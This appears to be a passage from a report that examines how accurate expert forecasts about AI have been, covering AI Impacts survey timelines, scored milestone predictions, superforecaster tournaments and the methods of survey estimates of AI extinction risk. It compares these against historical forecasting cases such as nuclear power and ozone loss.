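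None of these methods helps much with an event that has never happened, because there is no data series to extend and there are no similar cases to consult. None of these researchers scored forecasts of rare disasters either, and the closest test is still the record of reactor meltdowns, which contains three accidents.

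## When AI researchers expected AI to reach its milestones

AI researchers have been predicting when machines will be able to do everything people can since the 1950s, with no earlier case to learn from. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed hundreds or thousands of them at a time, using nearly identical questions. Their predictions for human-level AI can't be scored yet because no machine has reached that level. But the surveys also covered dozens of narrower tasks, such as writing simple Python code or folding laundry, and machines can now do many of these.

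### The dates for human-level AI

In the AI Impacts surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate when HLMI will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. For the 2023 survey, Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 15% took part.

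Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. The table uses the dates in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The "same wait" columns show what each date would have been if respondents had kept the previous survey's waiting time, as they should for an event with the same chance of happening every year.

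| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Same wait as last time | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Same wait as last time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – | 2136 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2067 | 2164 | 2142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2061 | 2116 | 2165 |

AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) first gave that year's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2059, so a one-year difference isn't meaningful. AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in 2026, under a headline that described advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought".

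Between 2016 and 2022 the researchers' forecast date for HLMI hardly moved, so the wait fell from 45 years to 38. That is a small change of opinion, as if they had raised the yearly chance of HLMI arriving from 1.5% to 1.8%. But their date for full automation moved 22 years later than the passage of time would explain. Because the answers to two similar questions moved in opposite directions, it is hard to claim that opinion had shifted at all.

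The change from 2022 to 2023 is much clearer. Both dates moved earlier, by 14 and 49 years relative to the constant-chance baseline, and the yearly chance of HLMI rose to about 2.8%. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues also invited authors from four more conferences and journals in 2023, but those authors answered much like the original group, so the new invitations do not explain the shift.

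Researchers' views on particular tasks changed far less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the predicted date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. A one-year change is larger than it sounds, because researchers already expected most of those tasks within a few years, but they still revised their general outlook by more.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed respondents from the 2016 survey, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) matched 49 of them individually. This avoided the problem that two surveys may differ because different people answered. As a group, these 49 moved their date for a 50% chance of HLMI from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57. With so few people the change was not statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that researchers were steadily moving their dates earlier. However, the researchers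 in the 2019 survey expected several of the nearer milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had.

### Why two similar questions gave dates 70 years apart

Full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In all three surveys, researchers expected this more than sixty years after HLMI. But an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a world with HLMI should have reached full automation or be very close to it.

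Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI. Before the people asked about full automation gave a date for it, they had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

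Small changes in question format also change the forecasts. In 2023 half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI by certain years. The first format produced a wait of 17 years and the second a wait of 34. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys that made the news, though the shift is real, since it also appeared among people who answered in the first format both times. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years when asked for a date, but a 30% chance when asked for the probability within 40 years.

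The averaging also affects the date. Suppose two researchers in five think full automation will take many centuries. The average of the five curves can't reach 50% until the other three are 83% sure, although those three may have passed 50% decades earlier. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and combining them involve judgement calls. A larger sample doesn't remove the need for these judgement calls. More people answered in 2023 than in 2022, which narrowed the margin of error around the average, but they disagreed with one another as widely as before.

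Definitions also differ between surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. The 2016 survey's later date of 2061 doesn't show that expectations moved back a decade or two, because the earlier poll set a much lower bar. It required a machine to do most human professions as well as a typical person, while the 2016 survey required machines to do everything better.

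### Scoring the 2016 milestones

About six and a half years after the 2016 survey, Levermore (2023) checked its forecasts for 32 tasks. The survey counted a task as feasible if a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year of trying, so Levermore subtracted that year and scored the forecasts at five and a half years. By this count, the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be feasible, and ten were. Some verdicts were debatable, and Levermore thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

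The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The researchers seem to have had the general pace about right, since they would have scored worse, about 0.27, if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and about 0.29 if they had expected every task sooner by the same factor. The score is less impressive than it looks, because someone who knew beforehand that ten of the 32 tasks would happen, and gave every task a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21.

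The researchers did have some idea which tasks would come first. AI had achieved four of the eight tasks they gave at least an even chance, compared with six of the other 24. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31. Levermore also rounded the probabilities down to the nearest one that respondents had given, which made the researchers' score somewhat worse than it should have been.

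AI progressed faster in text and code than the researchers had expected, and more slowly in games and robotics. They had given AI an even chance of writing good Python code by 2026, and it could do so by early 2023. They had given it an even chance of beating people at the video game Angry Birds by 2020, and by 2023 it had not.

When AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022 and 2023, researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared. A later date is reasonable for something that has not happened yet, but in October 2023 respondents still expected victory at the World Series of Poker and human-level speech transcription to come in the future, and Levermore had counted both as done seven months earlier. Either the researchers had stricter standards or they had not kept up with work outside their own specialities. Both explanations are worrying,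 because people will have trouble agreeing on what AI will do next if they disagree about what it can already do.

### Famous theorems

The researchers surveyed in 2016 thought two mathematical tasks were especially far off for AI. They gave it a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, by 2051, and a 50% chance of coming up with and proving theorems good enough for top journals by 2066. In December 2025 a system built by the start-up Axiom solved all twelve of that year's Putnam problems, though on some of them it took longer than students are allowed.

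Later surveys asked about a harder milestone, solving a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each in 2000, and by 2024 mathematicians had solved one. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need another 27 years, or until about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd reports a slightly later median date, about 2054, in the December 2024 survey.

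Todd also reports that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem. The median researcher had expected a wait of about 30 years, but the first of these results came after 21 months. If the yearly chance had been constant, a median wait of 30 years would imply about a 4% chance of a result that soon. The forecast was more likely wrong about how close AI was than unlucky, because by October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

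Other groups did a little better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel (LEAP) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for doubting AI companies' claims, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

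### Superforecasters and specialists

In 2022 Philip Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists spent months forecasting disasters and technological progress. Most of the questions look decades ahead, but some came due in 2025, including four about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the chance each group gave AI of doing at least as well as it did.

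| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42 at the July 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold. The median superforecaster had expected AI to win gold in 2035 and the median specialist in 2030. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43, so a single miss would prove little. But both groups gave less than an even chance to each of the four results, and the specialists' figure was at least double the superforecasters' each time. Superforecasters built their reputation on world events, where expecting things to go on as before usually works well, but AI test scores were rising too quickly for that approach.

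More recent forecasts come from LEAP, which surveys specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and compared some of its forecasts with the outcomes. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult original maths problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming contest problems. The evaluator METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time.

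| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, above most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most of the panel) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
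| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |

All five came in above the forecast, but by very different amounts. Todd attributes his misses to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed the pace would settle about halfway between the old one and the new one. He also thought about scores in percentage points. A score that doubles every few months goes from 2% to 4% to 8% to 16%, but someone who sees the first step and adds two points each time will expect 8% instead of 16%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both habits, and he says his forecasts improved.

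Superforecasters seem to have adjusted their forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters were no longer more cautious than experts, at least on this question.

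Long-range dates have been slower to change. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that LEAP's experts, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. The panel's organisers defined this as AI that outperforms the top tenth of human experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a person would cost. Although this definition leaves out robots, the date is later than the 2047 that AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI in 2023. The two surveys polled different people, so the gap doesn't show that forecasts moved later, but several years of being surprised by AI had not led the panel to give an early date.

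One of LEAP's best-known results was misreported. The organisers described three scenarios for 2030 and reported that experts gave the fastest a 23% chance. They had actually asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario when 2030 arrived, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. An answer of 23% could come from an expert who sees a 23% chance of a world so transformed that everyone will agree on it, or from one who is certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of the panel will call it fast.

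### Forecasts that came too soon

AI researchers have a much longer history of expecting too much. In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late, and the theorem took even longer. Simon's later forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years also failed.

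Forecasts about using AI in the physical world have also often been too early. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen. Hinton gave his advice about radiologists the same autumn. Both men were judging from how well software could interpret images, and the other parts of the job took longer to automate.

More recent examples come from the AI Forecast Ledger, a website that records prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted one as correct, the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal. The four misses were Hinton's prediction, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The website picks the most prominent forecasts,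 which are unlikely to be the most careful.

Some of these missed forecasts were fairly close. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its Claude model had written over 90% of the company's own code contributions in September, eighteen months after the forecast. Most other companies have not reached that level, so the forecast was still wrong, but at Anthropic it was off by a year, much closer than a forecast of a decade would have been.

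Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital grades his own predictions more gently. His *State of AI Report*, published each autumn, makes predictions for the next twelve months and scores them a year later. Of its ten predictions from 2025, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, according to Lee. Its newest list ends with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so that prediction will be hard to score.

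### Who came closest

Todd found that, over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. By his rule of thumb, when a company leader said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to eighteen. This is consistent with the Ledger's low score for company leaders, because the Ledger scores forecasts by whether they met their deadlines, while Todd looks at how far off they were. The scoring rule made the same difference for the military and dated technology forecasts in the previous section.

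People who expected rapid AI progress going into 2025 also forecast that year well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a group made up largely of junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. This supports their judgement about the year ahead but does little to support the 2030 date for HLMI.

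*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most detailed forecast of this kind. It describes how AI might automate AI research during 2027 and includes figures for company revenue and computing power along the way. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

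The scenario's forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. By August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave a 50% chance that AI would fully replace human AI researchers before 2029. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI's contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would put the world five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect this level of automation in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

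That is a large revision to base on one estimate. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on the same multiplying scale, a total speed-up of 2 times implies that AI contributed about 1.7 times (2 to the power 0.8), but METR's range implies anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times. The AI 2027 group's forecasts deserve some attention because they did well over the first 18 months, and its forecast for 2027 can be scored fairly soon, unlike a forecast for 2050.

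Todd's ranking is less reliable than the record of individual misses. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the revenue of AI companies all rose largely because AI models improved faster than before. A forecaster who misjudged that pace would miss all of them, so a dozen bad forecasts are closer to one mistake than to twelve. Acceleration also makes anyone who always expects rapid progress look accurate. That includes company leaders, who may know about unreleased models but also have products and shares to sell. In the decades after Simon and Newell's speech, people who always expected rapid progress would have ranked last.

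## What AI risk surveys ask and what they find

Surveys that ask AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task also ask whether such machines could lead to disaster. Respondents answer several different questions, few of which are about extinction alone, but journalists and campaigners often reduce the answers to one figure, a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction.

### Four versions of the question

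In the 2023 AI Impacts survey (Grace et al.), almost every respondent answered two questions about catastrophe. For the first, they assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. For the second, AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three versions. The basic version asked for the chance that advances in AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. Another asked for the chance that this will happen because people cannot control advanced AI. The third was the basic version limited to the next 100 years.

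| Question (2023) | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the basic version, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

AI Impacts says that 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions of the question, and that only 655 answered the version with a time limit because the others were answering a different one. Some critics had concluded from the 655 that most respondents skipped that version. In 2022, only 149 people answered the basic version and 162 answered the one about control. The widely repeated claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of humanity losing control of AI and going extinct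 therefore came from 162 people.

The answers are inconsistent. The third row of the table is higher than the second, though losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. The same was true in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause probably raised the estimate by making the disaster easier to picture. The first row is also oddly low. Its question assumes that HLMI exists, which should raise the estimate, and covers any extremely bad outcome, yet its mean is little more than half that of the second row. Some respondents may consider disempowerment bad but not extremely bad. Others may have given a lower number because they had to divide the probability among five outcomes.

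The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds similar contradictions in other answers. HLMI by definition does everything better than people, but the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be "vastly better" than people at all professions two years after HLMI arrived. His complaint is fair, though AI could be better than people at everything without being vastly better.

Nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover any outcome that would in effect be the end of humanity. It concedes that some respondents wrote in about other outcomes, and that AI researchers often seem more worried about those. It is therefore misleading to summarize the result as "a 5% chance of extinction" rather than "a 5% chance of extinction or something about as bad."

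### Why the mean is three times the median

On the basic version, the mean answer was 16.2% and the median 5%. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80%

The median answer is 5% and the mean is 16.4%. The two highest answers account for almost three-quarters of the mean, and no low answer can offset them because the lowest possible answer is 0%. If the two middle answers had been 2%, the median would have fallen to 2% but the mean only to 15.8%.

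The mean is the chance you get if you pick a researcher at random and believe that person's estimate. Someone preparing for a disaster has reason to care about the mean, because a worried minority might be right. But a few people who answer 90% can raise it a lot, whether or not they have thought hard about the number.

### A median that did not move

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median researcher in the 2016 survey gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. The median was also 5% in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved from 2061 to 2047 by 2023.

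| Survey | Median, extremely good outcome | Median, extremely bad outcome | Mean, extremely bad outcome | Share giving an extremely bad outcome 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20% | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | 10% | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 10% | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median stayed at 5% from 2022 to 2023, but opinion changed more than the median did. People like round numbers, and many answer exactly 5%, so the median stays there until a large group moves. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and a few more such answers would have raised the median to 10%. A year later, the share was 38%. By this measure, researchers became less worried in the same year that they brought their forecast for HLMI forward by 13 years.

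That combination could be reasonable. The question is conditional on HLMI being built, so an earlier date does not by itself call for a higher estimate. But an earlier date leaves less time to make the technology safe, and 70% of respondents in 2023 thought society should give AI safety research higher priority. If they thought lack of time was a large part of the danger, their estimates would probably have risen.

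Surveys by other teams have found different numbers. When Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked the same question in 2019, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The headline for AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes AI as "uncertain" and "unsafe" but doesn't show whether the median has changed.

### Who answers

The 2023 survey had a 15% response rate. The survey team offered each person $50 to complete it, which took about 16 minutes, after a trial in which people offered money replied much more often. An analysis of 199 surveys from 2003 found a median response rate of 26%, but only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. So 15% is respectable, though 85% of the researchers did not answer.

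People who fear AI may be more likely to take part in a survey about its future. AI Impacts tried to limit this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It then looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who had not responded. Women, researchers in industry and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were each less likely than average to take part, by about a third or somewhat more. People in Asia were also less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for Europeans and North Americans, so a fuller sample from Asia would have raised the estimate.

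These comparisons cannot show whether people with the same job and background differ in how much they worry. The best evidence on that comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Worry about AI is unlikely to have brought them to the survey, and their median on the extinction questions was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents said they had thought about the subject a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that AI surveys may attract too many people optimistic about what the field can achieve.

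AI Impacts makes a good case that the result isn't due to worried people being more likely to respond, but the exact figure of 5% is less secure. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of the people who didn't respond would have said the same, the median for everyone surveyed would be below 5%. The gap between 58% and 49% isn't large, and the share was already 48% among respondents who had worked in their field for 20 years or more. A better sample might well have produced a median of 2% or 3%, but it is much harder to see how it could have produced a median of one in ten thousand.

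Another problem with the 2022 survey was that only 73% of the people who started it finished, compared with 95% in 2023. Critics suspected that unconcerned people had given up partway through, and they had some grounds for this in 2022 but very little in 2023.

### The objection to asking about extinction at all

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to take the survey in 2023 after reading the questions. He explains why in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thinks many of the questions take for granted the point of view of people who fear extinction, and that some ask respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher expects. Almost any answer can then support an alarming headline. He would prefer a careful analysis of particular risks and how to address them.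 Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions gave no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. The article also connects the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Open Philanthropy, a funder closely linked to the movement, paid for part of the survey.

AI Impacts replies that funding for this work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. It adds that the survey asked half the respondents about ordinary harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction. It also thinks the guesses are worth having even if they are poor forecasts. The survey shows that some people who work in AI take extinction seriously, though people have often assumed that none do. And governments already rely on somebody's guess about the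 danger when they decide how strictly to regulate AI.

People who reacted as Dietterich did can have had only a limited effect on the result. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all of them had left because they disliked the questions, and all would have given extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%, including them would lower the share giving 5% or more from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. This is the extreme case, since people also leave surveys for unrelated reasons.

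Dietterich's stronger point is that the question itself can suggest the idea to respondents, and surveying more people cannot fix that. One way to test this is to see whether researchers raise extinction themselves. In the largest survey so far, Cian O'Donovan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes and worries. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% raised existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. A larger group worried about controlling future AI. The response rate was only about 4%, and AI Impacts complains that O'Donovan's team excluded about a fifth of the completed responses.

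The 3% and the 5% are compatible because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. A researcher may think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still name fraud as the main worry, because fraud is already happening. Together, the results suggest that many researchers will give extinction a noticeable probability when asked, but few think of it first. There is a similar hint in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where 55% of the respondents who were asked thought people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

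The answer format may matter even more. Researchers working on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. Some gave a percentage. Others first read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were nearly a million times lower.

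AI Impacts doubts that respondents who answered 5% meant something as small as one in a million. Someone who believed that and was rounding to a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many others answered 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers were sincere and the 5% answers were a mistake. Respondents who had thought a lot about AI's effects on society also gave a higher median, 9%, though they had presumably come across other small risks by then. These are good reasons to think that AI researchers mean roughly what they write, but they don't show that researchers can tell 5% from 0.5%. Nobody has yet given AI researchers the lightning example, though the experiment would be cheap.

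### A gap that months of debate did not close

The tournament gave people much more time to think than a 16-minute survey does. Superforecasters and specialists made their forecasts alone, then argued in teams and wrote out their reasons, and could revise their numbers as they went. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

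| Group | Extinction from AI by 2100 (median) |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Specialists in nuclear and biological risks | 2% |
| Specialists in AI | 3% |
| Specialists in extinction risks generally | 4.75% |

For the lesser catastrophe, the median at the end of the tournament was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among AI specialists. The two groups had by then spent months trying to persuade each other. Well-informed people usually disagree less after hearing each other's arguments, but here the gap hardly shrank. The groups were small, however, and the plausible range for the AI specialists' median runs from 0.5% to 10%.

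The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for the facts that divided them, but their forecasts barely changed. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%.

Superforecasters can argue that people who choose a career in AI risk already believed in it, and that predictions of the end of the world have a poor record. Specialists can argue that superforecasters don't know the technology and rely on past events to predict something with no precedent. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than specialists did on the four tournament questions about AI that have resolved. That supports the specialists on how fast AI will improve, but accurate forecasts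 of test scores don't guarantee accurate forecasts of extinction.

### Groups chosen for their interest in the subject

Estimates are much higher among people who have come together because of the risk. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security collected forecasts from their guests, who included leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety. The median among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers was 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% among people surveyed just before a Harvard event on the subject. The question was adapted from the AI Impacts survey, but it also asked people to suppose that AI development goes on "unimpeded", which may have raised the answers.

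People may study AI risk because they are worried, or worry because they have studied it. The survey numbers do not show which, so they are not enough reason to dismiss these groups as biased. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI professionals and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. This fits both explanations, because people who find the subject silly are unlikely to learn its vocabulary. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, but 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

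Other surveys have used lower thresholds or different kinds of question, and their results are easy to confuse with the ones above. In 2022, 36% of 327 natural language processing researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if nobody takes special precautions. But a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the Fukushima accident would count because of its losses.

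In the newest survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have shifted, but the two questions differ enough that the comparison is only suggestive.

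*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the basic AI Impacts question. The models learned from human text, which includes a great deal about AI risk and probably the surveys themselves, so their answers are not independent of human opinion.

### Why nobody can score the answers

A rain forecast can be scored the next day, but the basic AI Impacts question has no deadline, so "no" can never be confirmed because extinction could still happen later. The version with a 100-year limit has a deadline of 2123, and the question about outcomes after HLMI cannot begin to resolve until somebody builds it. Disempowerment is also hard to score because it counts only if it is permanent, and no observer could be sure of that at the time.

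We also learn very little about which forecasts are right by waiting. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction within a century, another gives it 0.4%, and both spread the risk evenly over the years. The first then gives humanity a 99.5% chance of surviving the next decade, and the second gives it 99.96%. Someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would, after humanity survived the decade, give the second a 50.1% chance of being right. After a century, that would rise to about 51%. Forecasts of reactor accidents, which were also rare, were easier to test because there were hundreds of reactors to observe, whereas there is only one human species.

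The 2022 tournament faced this problem in rewarding careful answers. For questions that would not resolve for decades, it paid participants partly for predicting what the other forecasters would say. This gives people a reason to take the question seriously and to understand the other side. But it measures how well people know each other's opinions, and physicists in the 1940s could have scored well by predicting one another's figure for the speed of light even though that figure was wrong.

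## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nobody can score AI researchers' answers about extinction, so the next best evidence is how experts did on questions whose answers we now know. The table compares the main cases. The waiting time is measured from the forecast shown to the first clear shift of opinion towards what happened.

| Case | Kind of claim | What experts first said | Error | Time until opinion moved | What moved it |
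|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with low-wage countries | Average effect, who loses | About a tenth of the rise in wage inequality, modest harm (1995) | Harm to exposed towns and workers far too low | About 17 years | Comparisons of local labour markets |
| Automation | Who loses | Millions permanently without work (1964) | Too pessimistic: unemployment fell to 3.8% | 2 years | Higher demand and falling unemployment |
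| Computers and productivity | Average effect | 1.2% growth a year (1996) | Too low by about 2 points a year | 3 to 5 years | Revised statistics |
| World nuclear capacity in 2000 | Construction | 3,600 GW (1974) | Ten times too high | Under 6 years | Slower demand, fewer orders |
| Cost of US reactors | Cost | Utilities' estimates (1966–1977) | Plants cost three times as much | About 8 years | Rising costs at earlier plants |
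| Reactor meltdowns | Catastrophe | 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (1975) | Perhaps too low: three accidents, one expected | 4 years | Outside review, then Three Mile Island |
| Ozone loss | Average effect, catastrophe | 7.5% in the long run (1976) | Missed a 40% spring loss over Antarctica | 9 years | Antarctic measurements |
| Recombinant DNA | Catastrophe | Possible new diseases (1974) | Too pessimistic: no outbreak in 50 years | About 5 years | Experiments, advice from disease specialists |
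| Solar power | Cost | Falling 2.6% a year (for 2010–2020) | Too slow: 15% a year | Over 10 years, still incomplete | Market prices |
| AI test results | Capability | 2% to 9% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 (2022) | Too slow: gold in July 2025 | About a year | ChatGPT and later models |
| AI catastrophe | Catastrophe | 5% (2016) | Unknown | Median unchanged by 2023 | – |

Expert opinion changed sooner when someone investigated the question directly. Biologists gave altered bacteria to mice, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked outsiders to check its own study. Nobody made a similar effort to compare local labour markets until the damage from Chinese imports was years old. Changes in opinion did not always bring experts closer to the truth. The estimate of ozone loss more than doubled and then fell to a fraction of its peak before anyone reported the ozone hole.

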